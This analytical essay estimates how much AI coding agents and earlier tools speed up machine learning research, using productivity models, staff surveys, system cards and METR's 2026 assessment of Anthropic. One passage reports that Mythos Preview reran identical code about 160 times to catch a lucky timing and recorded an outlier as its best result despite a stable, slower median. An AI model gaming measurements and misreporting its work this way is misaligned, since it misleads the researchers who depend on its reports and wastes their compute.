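A team that has spent six months rebuilding around a new tool and has seen no gain may be about to recover, or it may have chosen a tool that doesn't help. People can defend any tool indefinitely by promising later gains without saying when they will come.

The slowdown in METR's early-2025 trial shows how hard it can be to tell whether time lost to a new tool leads to later gains. Inexperience with the tools may explain part of the slowdown. But developers have since gained experience while the models have become much better, so a speedup today wouldn't show that the early slowdown helped produce it.

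Uncounted assets don't always produce a J-curve. R&D spending also comes with large uncounted assets, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues found almost no J-curve there, because that investment has grown steadily for decades. Uncounted assets also can't explain why US productivity growth slowed after 2004. In a revised version of the paper, the gap between their productivity estimate and the official one grew from 11.3% at the end of 2004 to 15.9% at the end of 2017. That is only about 0.3% a year, too little to explain a drop of 1.23 percentage points in annual growth.

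But their method infers the value of uncounted assets from stock prices. If investors are too optimistic about AI, it will overestimate those assets, so we can't use it to determine whether AI companies are really investing in future productivity or are just overvalued.

Better evidence would come from inside the labs. Time records could show whether a team spends many hours on rebuilding. If it doesn't, a J-curve can't explain its poor results. The team could also write down in advance how large a gain it expects and by what date. A lab with many teams could rebuild their setups one after another in random order, then check whether the teams that started earlier are further ahead. This comparison would have to include the teams that gave up.

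A lab could also test the tool and the rebuilding separately by randomly assigning similar tasks to four conditions and using the same AI model throughout. The made-up numbers below show the speed of work compared with the old setup without AI.

| | Old setup | Rebuilt setup |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| With AI | 1.0 | 1.5 |

With these results, the AI tool doesn't help in the old setup but makes work 1.36 times as fast in the rebuilt one, as we would expect if its benefits depend on reorganizing the work. If the bottom-right number were 1.1 instead, the tests and cleaner code would have helped people a little, and the AI tool would have added nothing.

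## How much did earlier tools speed up machine learning research?

AI agents are the latest of several tools that have each made one part of machine learning research take much less time or effort. Since about 2009, researchers have gained fast chips for training, software that calculates derivatives, shared datasets and models, automatic tuning, and programs that record their experiments. If one of these had clearly changed the pace of the field, its effect would be a useful guide to what agents might do.

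### Faster training runs

Researchers began training neural networks on GPUs because ordinary processors were too slow for large models. *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors* (Raina, Madhavan and Ng, 2009) reported training up to 70 times as fast on a GPU as on a dual-core processor. (The maximum is 55 in another version of the abstract.) The GPU cut the time to train one network with 100 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) from several weeks to about a day.

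Unlike faster coding, GPUs cut the time people spend waiting for results. In the made-up project that tested a new order of documents, training took 20 of the original 38 days. If training became 20 times as fast, the project would take 19 days, a speedup of 2, compared with 1.31 from coding ten times as fast. With both, it would take 10 days, a speedup of 3.8. That is more than the 2.6 you get by multiplying the separate speedups, because each tool removes a delay that limited the gain from the other.

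The runs didn't stay short, though. Raina and colleagues had complained that slow training forced researchers to use smaller models or less data, so people with more computing power trained bigger models. *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning* (Ranzato, Monga and colleagues, 2012) describes training a network with a billion connections for three days on 1,000 machines. As in Gustafson's law, researchers used the added computing power to do more work in the time they were willing to wait.

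### Less work by hand

Training a network requires the gradient, which measures how the error changes when each parameter changes. Researchers used to derive and code the gradient by hand for each new design. Mistakes were hard to spot because a network with a slightly wrong gradient could still learn, though badly. With Theano, and later TensorFlow and PyTorch, the researcher writes only the model and the software computes the gradient. Caffe did something similar for networks built from ready-made layers, but anyone who invented a new layer still had to write its gradient.

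Nobody seems to have measured how much research time these frameworks saved. They must have made deriving gradients enormously faster, since hours of algebra became seconds of computing. But if gradients took 20% of the work on a project, automating them made the project at most 1.25 times as fast. The frameworks may have helped more by encouraging people to try designs they would never have worked out by hand.

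Shared datasets saved researchers from each collecting and labeling their own, and pretrained models let them start from someone else's training run. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that learned to imitate a larger one, BERT. It kept 97% of BERT's capabilities and took 3% of the compute, not counting the compute used to train BERT itself. If a lab trains BERT once and makes ten small models from it, it uses 1.3 times BERT's compute in total. Ten separate runs that each used as much compute as BERT would take 7.7 times that total.

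Public datasets have also become much better. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using combinations of datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2025. The newest dataset matched the oldest's benchmark scores with 12 times less compute, and the newest design reduced compute 3.7-fold. Using both reduced it only about 15-fold, not the 44-fold you get by multiplying the two gains. Patel and Han warn that careful data filtering may matter less for large models, and that much of the work on model design went into making large runs possible. These figures measure how much the models improved, not how much time better datasets saved researchers.

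Automated tuning replaces a researcher's guesses about training settings with a program that tries many combinations. Architecture search does the same for the model's structure. Both save researchers' attention but can use a lot of computation. For example, trying every combination of four values for each of five settings takes 4⁵ = 1,024 runs. There seems to be no general estimate of how much these tools sped up research. Tuning is also still a problem. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared old and new training methods and warn that better settings for the old ones could shrink the gaps they found.

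Experiment trackers record which code, data and settings produced each result. *On the Effectiveness of Machine Learning Experiment Management Tools* (Idowu, Osman and colleagues, 2022) said that "no hard empirical data exists" on how effective or valuable these tools are. Later tests looked at whether trackers help people find facts about their past runs, but they don't show how much trackers speed up research.

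### Did algorithms start improving faster?

A tool that greatly sped up research should eventually make algorithms improve faster. Researchers usually measure this improvement by how quickly the compute needed for a fixed result falls. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that matching AlexNet, a landmark image classifier from 2012, took 44 times less compute by 2019. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed for language models to reach a fixed level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012.

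Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put models on a single capability scale by combining 38 benchmarks. They assumed that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where b measures the quality of the algorithms and data. Among the best models, b rose by 0.297 a year. They estimated k at 0.168 from three families of Llama models, whose members differ in size but share a training method. To raise capability by 0.297 with compute alone, a lab would need e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, times as much. The estimate depends heavily on k. Using one family at a time gives anything from 4x to 20x a year, and the full range of uncertainty is 1x to 50x.

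| Estimate | Fixed result | Period | Fall in compute needed per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | AlexNet's accuracy on images | 2012–2019 | 1.7x |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Accuracy at predicting text | 2012–2023 | 2.8x |
| Patel and Han | Score on ten fairly easy benchmarks | 2019–2025 | 1.6x |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Combined capability score | Up to 2025 | 6x |

The studies measured different abilities in different ways, and Patel and Han's low figure covers recent years, so the rise from 1.7x to 6x doesn't show an acceleration. Epoch AI found published estimates for pretraining that ranged from 1.1x to 300x a year.

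Comparing earlier and later years within one dataset is fairer. Ho and colleagues (2024) did this by testing whether the halving time changed at the start of each year from 2016 to 2020. They found a notable change only in 2017. TensorFlow had appeared in late 2015, and both PyTorch and the Transformer arrived around 2017, so the data can't separate their effects.

The test could also have missed a substantial speedup. The estimated halving time was 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.5 to 14.3. A tool that made software progress 1.5 times as fast would have shortened it to 5.6 months, well within that interval. Splitting the data into earlier and later models makes each estimate even less precise.

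These datasets could hardly show a break caused by GPUs. They begin in 2012, when AlexNet was already using GPUs, so they have almost no earlier period for comparison. They also measure the number of calculations needed to train a model, not the time those calculations take. Making training 70 times as fast therefore doesn't change the measure unless researchers use the time saved to find better algorithms.

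There is better evidence of a recent acceleration, but it is in capabilities, which also depend on compute. Ho and colleagues' 2025 paper found that the best models' scores had improved 1.95 times as fast since April 2024 as before. But in simulated data with no acceleration, the same method found one 38% of the time. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. The first of these came out in September 2024, five months after the estimated break, so the date is imprecise at best. If Epoch AI is right about the cause, the break came from a new kind of model and is little evidence about the effect of research tools, though they may have helped someone find the idea sooner.

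### Everything else was growing too

Labs gained staff and computing power in the same years that the new tools arrived. Training compute for notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year, according to an estimate that Gundlach and colleagues cite. If experiment compute grew as fast, then by Greenblatt's rule for combining labor and compute, two years of compute growth alone should have made software progress about 3.6 times as fast. The 2024 test found no clear sign of a speedup that large, probably in part because ideas kept getting harder to find. Such large opposing effects could easily hide the effect of a tool that made researchers 1.5 times as productive, especially if people took time to learn to use it.

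The measured trend may reflect growth in compute rather than a steady flow of discoveries. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88% of the efficiency gains they could account for up to 2023, on a logarithmic scale, to two changes that help more as compute grows: the switch from the older LSTM design to the Transformer, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. Labs that kept adding compute would have seemed to make algorithmic progress every year, even without another discovery.

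The measured rate of progress also depends on which model is used for comparison. A series of ever larger modern models becomes 63% more efficient each year relative to an LSTM, but it is always twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer, so by that comparison it makes no progress. These results extrapolate from training runs about 100,000 times smaller than those of 2023, so the exact shares could be far off. If they are roughly right, the historical trend reflects growth in compute more than researchers' productivity.

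The trend also already includes whatever earlier tools contributed, so AI speeds up progress beyond the trend only if it adds more than new tools usually do. Suppose ordinary new tools make researchers 10% more productive every year, or 1.21 times as productive after two years. If AI instead makes them 1.5 times as productive over those two years, and replaces the other new tools they would have had, they are only 1.24 times (1.5/1.21) as productive as the trend would have made them. If the same gain took a little over four years, it would only match the trend.

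### No silver bullet

Software engineers hoped for one transformative tool long before AI agents existed. In *No Silver Bullet*, Brooks (1986) predicted that no single development in technology or management would bring a tenfold improvement in productivity, reliability or simplicity within a decade.

Brooks divided the difficulty of writing software into two parts. Essential difficulty lies in working out exactly what a program should do, designing it and testing the design. Accidental difficulty comes from the tools people have, such as awkward programming languages or too little computer time. A tool that removes accidental difficulty leaves the essential work unchanged, so by Amdahl's law it can bring a tenfold gain only if accidental difficulty takes up at least nine tenths of the effort.

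Each tool that removes accidental difficulty leaves less for later tools to remove. Brooks reports that most observers credited high-level programming languages with at least a fivefold gain in productivity. If the gain was exactly fivefold, programmers were left with 20% of their original work. Another tool could then bring a tenfold gain by removing accidental difficulty only if at least nine tenths of the remaining work was accidental. That would mean at least 98% of the original work had been accidental, which Brooks would have found very hard to believe.

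Gradient frameworks and experiment trackers fit this account well, since they save researchers algebra and bookkeeping but leave them to decide which idea to try. GPUs fit it less well, because training a model is often the only way to find out whether a machine learning idea is right. Brooks called a shortage of machine time an accidental difficulty, but faster training also helps with testing the design, which he considered part of the essential difficulty.

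Brooks recommended buying software instead of building it, and reusing datasets and models is similar. If n people use a program, its developers' productivity is in effect multiplied by n. A large gain from pretrained models would therefore support Brooks's advice, even if the gain exceeded tenfold for people who needed exactly what the existing model could do.

None of these cases shows a single tool making machine learning research as a whole ten times as fast, but nobody measured that, so Brooks's prediction hasn't been rigorously tested. The total improvement in algorithms doesn't contradict it. Ho and colleagues extrapolate a 22,000-fold gain over about nine years, but a field can double the efficiency of its algorithms every eight months without its researchers becoming any more productive. Brooks would be wrong only if a single tool had made those doublings come much faster.

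### Can AI agents do the essential part?

Brooks doubted that AI would be an exception, because "the hard thing about building software is deciding what to say, not saying it". In 1986, that was a reasonable judgment about programs that applied rules collected from human experts, and it would also be a fair objection to an AI that only typed code faster. But today's agents can also propose experiments, design software and interpret results, so the essential work no longer puts a fixed limit on the speedup.

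If half of a researcher's work is essential, AI that removes the other half must also speed up the essential half fivefold to produce a tenfold gain. So whether agents can break Brooks's rule depends mostly on how good they are at the work that earlier tools left to people.

Some of that work may be easier to automate than it sounds. Patel and Han report Greenblatt's remark that many past improvements in training data look like ones automated researchers could find by testing. An agent could filter a dataset in many ways, train a small model on each version and keep the best, without deeply understanding why it worked. It would still need chips for the tests, and the method that works best on small models may not work best on large ones.

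Unlike most earlier tools, agents also have no obvious point at which further improvement stops helping, because each new model can take over tasks that the last one couldn't do. Once a framework computes gradients correctly and quickly, there is little to gain from a better one. Brooks made the same point about interactive computing, where faster responses stop helping once the delay is too short for a person to notice, at about a tenth of a second.

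The lack of a clear break in the historical trend is therefore only weak evidence against a large speedup from agents. The earlier tools could have caused a moderate speedup that isn't visible in the data, and most of them did far less of a researcher's job. The lack of a break is a better reason to doubt forecasts based on coding speed alone, because a 70-fold speedup of another important step did not visibly change the trend.

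## Does faster coding make algorithms improve faster?

If coding becomes five times as fast and nothing else changes, algorithms probably improve about 1.3 to 1.6 times as fast, and AI as a whole about 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast. These figures assume that coding used to be half of a researcher's job, that the lab gets no more chips for experiments, and that software accounts for half of normal AI progress.

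| Step | Amdahl's law | Cobb-Douglas |
|---|---|---|
| Coding uplift | 5x | 5x |
| Researcher uplift | 1.67x | 2.24x |
| Software progress multiplier (researcher uplift to the power 0.55) | 1.32x | 1.56x |
| Overall progress multiplier | 1.16x | 1.28x |

Extra code can partly make up for a shortage of other work under Cobb-Douglas, but not under Amdahl's law. The exponent of 0.55 comes from Greenblatt's rule for combining labor and compute. In the Cobb-Douglas column, a 400% gain in coding speed becomes a 124% gain for the researcher, then a 56% gain for software and a 28% gain overall.

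### Changing one assumption at a time

The next table starts from the 1.28x in the Cobb-Douglas column and changes one assumption in each row.

| Assumption | Range | Overall progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Coding's share of the job before AI | 20% to 80% | 1.10x to 1.52x |
| Coding uplift | 3x to 10x | 1.18x to 1.44x |
| σ between coding and other work | 0 to 2 | 1.16x to 1.41x |
| Exponent on researcher uplift | 0.3 to 0.7 | 1.14x to 1.38x |
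| Software's share of normal progress | 50% to 80% | 1.28x to 1.45x |

Coding's share of the job matters most, and the data on it is among the worst. The other assumptions matter too, and errors in the same direction add up. If coding is five times as fast, the least favorable values of the other four assumptions give an overall multiplier of 1.03x, and the most favorable give 2.4x.

Faster coding alone is unlikely to double the overall pace. In the Cobb-Douglas case, coding would have to become about 54 times as fast. Under Amdahl's law, even instant coding would make the overall pace only 1.23 times as fast. A lab that doubles its pace has therefore probably also sped up other work, or moved into a range where these formulas no longer hold.

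### Estimates from 2024 to mid-2026

Between November 2024 and March 2025, AI Futures asked a few current and former frontier researchers how much AI was speeding up algorithmic progress at their companies. Four gave answers between 1.05x and 1.3x, which AI Futures summarized as about 1.1x to 1.2x, and a fifth said 2x. AI Futures suspected that even the low answers were too high, because people underestimate how much smaller the speedup in progress is than the speedup in labor. At least two respondents seemed to confuse these two speedups elsewhere in the survey.

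By February 2026, the questions were mostly about people's own productivity. Anthropic asked 16 staff how much Claude Opus 4.6 increased theirs, and their answers ranged from 1.3x to 8x. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives the median as 2x and the mean as 2.5x.

METR reviewed Anthropic's Risk Report from that month, in which Anthropic relied on a staff survey to argue that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR thought the survey was little evidence either way. Too few people had taken part, the answer options were too coarse, and METR wanted the questions framed differently. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it.

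METR's own survey of technical workers has some of the same problems. Respondents thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times by March 2027. METR's staff gave lower answers than any other group, possibly because they knew that developers had misjudged their own speedups before. The rise over time may be more reliable than the level, since people who exaggerate probably do so for both years, but respondents estimated the 2025 figure from memory a year later.

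In *My picture of the present in AI*, Greenblatt estimates that, as of the start of April 2026, the speedup was 1.6x for engineering, up from 1.4x at the start of the year, and 1.15x to 1.2x for overall progress.

Days later, Anthropic published a system card describing the abilities and risks of its model Mythos Preview. Technical staff reported a productivity gain of about 4x from using AI. But Anthropic estimated that overall progress was less than twice as fast, partly because promising ideas need testing at scale.

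Anthropic's own capability index showed that its models had recently been improving 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on which earlier model marks the change. Anthropic interviewed the people behind the advances and concluded that AI hadn't helped much. Outsiders can't check most of this evidence, and people may fail to credit AI for small time savings that gave them more time to think.

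Anthropic also argued that any acceleration that led to Mythos Preview would have come from earlier models, not from Mythos Preview itself. Redwood Research's Greenblatt thinks this reasoning is backward, because if weaker models had already sped up research a lot, a stronger one should speed it up even more.

Todd offers a different reason to doubt that AI help caused the jump. On Anthropic's index, Mythos Preview represented about six months of progress in two months, so AI would have had to triple the pace. Todd thinks a labor speedup of around 1.6x would raise the pace only about 1.2x. An unusually large training run or a fluke in a single data point seems a likelier explanation.

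### Two routes to a similar answer

In reply to the system card, Greenblatt guessed that AI was making Anthropic's staff as productive as if they worked 1.55 times as fast, or 1.75 times as fast for research engineering alone. Greenblatt agrees with Anthropic that the overall pace of progress hadn't doubled. But Anthropic reported a large gain in productivity and assumed that it had a weak effect on progress, whereas Greenblatt thinks the gain was much smaller and that such gains have a stronger effect.

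The table combines their assumptions, with software making up two thirds of normal progress. The exponent of 0.25 is roughly what Anthropic's figures imply if its staff survey measured serial speed.

| Researcher uplift | Exponent of 0.25 | Exponent of 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.55x (Greenblatt) | 1.08x | 1.18x |
| 4x (Anthropic's staff) | 1.28x | 1.76x |

Each side's assumptions about productivity and the exponent give a modest speedup. But if Anthropic's staff were right about their productivity and Greenblatt is right about the exponent, the pace of progress had already nearly doubled by April. Greenblatt takes this possibility seriously. Evidence of a true 4x productivity gain would have moved Greenblatt's median forecast for AI that can take over coding from four years away to about 1.3 years away.

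Greenblatt's lower guess for labor seems more believable, because surveys like Anthropic's tend to overstate gains. Anthropic's poll of 130 research staff, which also gave 4x, asked only about projects people would have worked on anyway. This was meant to avoid one source of error, but Anthropic warned that many respondents may not have thought carefully about the definition. By July, Kwa thought researcher uplift was probably above 2x.

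### The case that ideas and large tests set the pace

Faster coding does little to improve algorithms if most of the gains come from a few ideas whose benefits only appear in large training runs. The best evidence for this view comes from Gundlach and colleagues, who trained small language models and removed newer techniques one at a time to see how much compute each one saved. Most cut compute by less than a factor of two. All the tested techniques together, including the switch from the LSTM to the Transformer, cut it by a factor of 7.9, less than the 21.7 expected from multiplying their separate effects.

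In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the Transformer's advantage grew with scale, from about 8-fold for an easy target to 29-fold for a harder one. By extrapolation, it was about 77-fold at the amounts of compute that labs used in 2017. The researchers suggest that some methods might even do worse in small tests and better in large ones, and a lab would probably discard those.

The second large gain they identify came from correcting a mistake about scale. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues published a rule for dividing training compute between a larger model and more text. DeepMind researchers showed in 2022 that labs should use much more text than this rule recommended. By 2023, the correction gave an estimated 3.7-fold saving in compute. Running the same small tests faster would have been very unlikely to reveal the mistake, because the two rules work about equally well at the sizes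 Kaplan and colleagues had tested, and the older one does worse only in larger runs.

AI coding agents can also produce more tests without improving their quality. The Anthropic system card describes a session in which someone asked Mythos Preview to speed up a program. After it finished improving the program, it ran about 160 more experiments, many of them on identical code, to get a lucky measurement. It recorded one unusually fast run of 7.473 microseconds as a new best, although it had noted a stable median of about 7.58. A lab that trusted such results would waste computing power on improvements that don't exist.

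Anthropic also checked several early reports that Mythos Preview had made a major discovery, and found that the model had contributed less than the reports claimed. In some cases, it had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Staff named research taste and checking its own work among the model's main weaknesses. One could reasonably conclude from this evidence that labs lack good ideas, and that faster coding mostly helps them carry out the ones they have.

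If training compute drives most progress, faster coding matters even less. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that compute explains most advances by the best models, while shared algorithmic progress and developers' own techniques contribute only modestly. If software accounted for only a fifth of normal progress, the 1.56x software multiplier in the worked case would raise the overall pace by 11% instead of 28%. Kaplan, who has access to Anthropic's internal figures, says algorithms have contributed the most in recent years. That is a good reason to doubt that software's share is so low at Anthropic, though other labs may differ.

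### The case that cheap tests set the pace

The opposite view is that researchers already have plenty of ideas, and that many good ones fail because nobody implements them well. Suppose 10 of a lab's next 100 ideas would improve its models if implemented properly. If bugs or badly chosen settings ruin the tests of five of those 10, the lab finds five improvements. If coding agents check each test and tune its settings, so that only two of the 10 fail this way, the lab finds eight. That is 1.6 times as many improvements from the same number of final tests, although the tuning may take some compute.

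SGD and Adam are two methods of adjusting a model's parameters as it learns, and their history shows how much settings can matter. Researchers long thought SGD was much worse than Adam for training Transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues cite later work that found only a very small difference with the right settings. They themselves found it nearly impossible to make SGD work when the model learned from more than 128 examples at a time. A researcher who tries a new idea once, with settings that suit the old method, can easily reject it by mistake.

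Small tests can also reveal more about large runs than they first seem to. Gundlach and colleagues detected the Transformer's growing advantage using models with fewer than 30 million parameters, by training them at many sizes and extrapolating the trend. Kaplan and colleagues' rule was wrong partly because of how they counted parameters and set up the start of training. More careful small experiments could have caught both problems. Someone has to write and debug the code for all those sizes and settings, so faster coding makes such careful experiments easier to run.

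Anthropic argues that paradigm-shifting ideas arrive years apart and that most progress between them is incremental. Researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. AI is very good at parts of this loop. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3x faster on average in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52x in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4x. Anthropic warns that these numbers depend on how inefficient the starting code is, so they don't mean real training runs became 52 times as fast.

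AI agents can also do some of the thinking between tests. In one Anthropic experiment, they worked on how a weaker model could supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23% of this gap in roughly a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. However, people had chosen the problem and the scoring method. The experiment supports both sides of the question, because the agents found a much better method with cheap tests, but a larger test was needed to show that the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models.

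AI may also improve research judgment. Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, and asked several models to suggest a next step. An AI judge preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. But in another 127 cases, where the researcher had made a strong choice, the models' suggestions beat it only about 20% of the time. So AI might help researchers avoid some wasted tests, even if it can't yet choose a research direction as well as they can.

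Both views seem partly right. How right each one is depends largely on how many failed ideas at a frontier lab were bad and how many were only badly tested, which nobody seems to have counted.

### How much past progress could faster coding have sped up?

On a logarithmic scale, the two large changes account for 88% of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues could explain, and smaller techniques account for the other 12%. If faster coding had made only the smaller techniques arrive 1.56 times as fast, software progress would have been 1.07 times as fast.

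That is probably too low. Gundlach and colleagues could explain a 3,360-fold gain, but Ho and colleagues had earlier estimated a 22,000-fold gain. Better data and many small techniques could account for the difference. If they account for all of it, the two large changes contributed 72% and everything else 28%, which raises the software multiplier to 1.16x. The multiplier would be higher still if faster coding had also helped researchers find the large changes sooner.

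These calculations extrapolate from very small models, and other data can't show whether the extrapolation is right. Ho and colleagues wrote in a 2025 paper that they had too little data to test in detail whether algorithms improve faster at larger scales.

Algorithm research has also changed since 2023. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training. One of these, reinforcement learning, needs many automatically graded practice tasks, which take a lot of code to build. Faster coding may therefore help more with today's algorithms than it would have with those of the 2010s.

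### Will the gains keep coming?

If better algorithms pay off only at larger scales, faster research will run into a limit unless training runs also grow. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* illustrates this with an extreme model:

capability = min(A, T) × T

Here A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. With T at 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising A further to 20 adds nothing. Benefiting from the better algorithms would require more compute.

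The best reply, from the same paper, is that labs may have found methods that suit large runs because they were scaling up and had little reason to look for others. A lab with a fixed supply of chips would search for methods that work well at its current scale, as academic groups already do to some extent. This is plausible, but it means we can't simply assume that such a lab would progress at the historical rate.

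Gains could also come in spurts, because AI helps more with some algorithms than others. Suppose two processes each take half of a training run's compute. If coding agents make one of them ten times as efficient, the whole run becomes 1.82 times as efficient, and it can't become more than twice as efficient until someone improves the other process. This is Amdahl's law again, with compute in place of working hours. Agents are likely to help most with changes that are easy to check, such as making existing code run faster, and less with finding better model designs, which are harder to check.

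Some evidence already suggests that agents run out of easy improvements. In a METR study described in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. They found cheap improvements at first but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars per run. People's returns fell much more slowly, and each 1% speedup cost roughly $2,500 in labor. However, the paper also reports that OpenAI increased the share of its research compute used by internal coding agents 100-fold in the six months to July 2026. This shows that OpenAI finds the agents valuable, but not how much faster its algorithms improve.

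The paper also estimates whether AI's help is strong enough to keep accelerating progress without more people or chips. It measures capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For progress to keep accelerating, by the paper's rough calculation, each additional point would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, so productivity would have had to rise about ninefold between them. Even the 4x that Anthropic's staff reported works out to only 9% per point, and Greenblatt's 1.55x to about 3%.

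Those percentages are averages over more than a year, and the latest models may add more per point than earlier ones. The median answer in Anthropic's surveys rose from 2x for Opus 4.6 to 4x for Mythos Preview, which came out about two months later. If even half of that increase was real, the average understates how much AI's help was growing by spring 2026.

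## What does one lab's faster progress imply about its researchers?

The estimates so far start from how much AI helps researchers and calculate how that should change a lab's pace of progress. In November 2026, METR published an estimate of one lab's actual pace, which makes it possible to work backward to how much faster its researchers must be working.

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR based its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on eleven weeks of access to the company, from August 12 to October 29. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes a team equal to about two and a half full-time people. The team held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports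 that the team saw scores for unreleased models but didn't ask to try the models.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3x or 3x.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5x to 2.8x. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about how difficult the benchmark tasks are give estimates from 1.1x to 2.9x, and Brinsa reports that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

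When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4x, and METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case 1.4x could be the misleading figure.

METR also guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It thinks other factors probably mattered a lot in late 2025, when the acceleration began. Anthropic's staff didn't agree on AI's share.

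Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR says Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the details could help other developers move faster. The removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Much of it had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the question. But the estimates of algorithmic progress would have given outsiders the software progress multiplier, the next step in the chain, which they now have to calculate from assumptions.

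Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Brinsa quotes him as writing that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much".

### How close was Anthropic to its own threshold?

In the public version of its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research a lot, but by less than 2x. Benzinga (2026) reported that the company had become less confident in that judgment because its most concrete tests no longer captured improvements in its models.

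Brinsa reports that the private version's central estimate was just below 2, and that Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low but still found it plausible that the true factor exceeded 2. From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97x. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR as saying that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters little in practice, but a reader who is told only "less than 2" might imagine 1.3.

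The factor matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at 2. As Cotra summarizes the policy, overall progress has to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI has to be a plausible cause. Anthropic wrote in its filing for a stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the redacted parts.

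METR's 2x uses a different baseline, so it doesn't settle the question. If Anthropic sustained faster progress than in METR's baseline period at some point before AI helped much, the speedup relative to that earlier progress would be less than 2x. But if AI was already helping by mid-2025, METR's baseline includes some of that help, and the speedup relative to research without AI would be more than 2x.

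### Working backward to labor

Cotra starts from an overall multiplier of 2 and calculates what it implies about Anthropic's researchers.

1. Training compute grows at its usual rate, so software progress has to supply the whole acceleration. It must be about 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 times, because both the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.
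2. If labor and experiment compute matter equally and compute doesn't change, labor's exponent is 0.5, so the labor speedup is the square of the software multiplier. That gives 4x to 9x.
3. Faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner, so holding the new pace takes more and more labor. Cotra's guess for the speedup needed by now is about 10x.

In symbols, the first two steps are

labor speedup = [1 + (overall multiplier − 1)/s]^(1/α)

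where s is software's share of normal progress and α is labor's exponent. The table sets s at two thirds and applies the formula to several readings of METR's result, as if AI caused all of the acceleration.

| Overall multiplier | Software multiplier | Labor speedup if α = 0.5 | If α = 0.55 | If α = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.45 | 2.1x | 2.0x | 3.5x |
| 1.4 | 1.6 | 2.6x | 2.4x | 4.8x |
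| 1.7 | 2.05 | 4.2x | 3.7x | 11x |
| 2 | 2.5 | 6.3x | 5.3x | 21x |
| 3 | 4 | 16x | 12x | 102x |

Using Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 instead of 0.5 makes little difference, but using a much lower exponent makes a huge difference. METR's uncertainty about the pace also matters a lot, because each step of the backward calculation magnifies it. Multipliers of 1.3 and 3 differ by a factor of 2.3, but at α = 0.5 they imply labor speedups that differ by a factor of nearly 8.

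The formula also assumes that a point on AECI always takes the same proportional increase in effective compute. If points have become easier to gain for some other reason, the measured pace overstates how much faster the researchers are.

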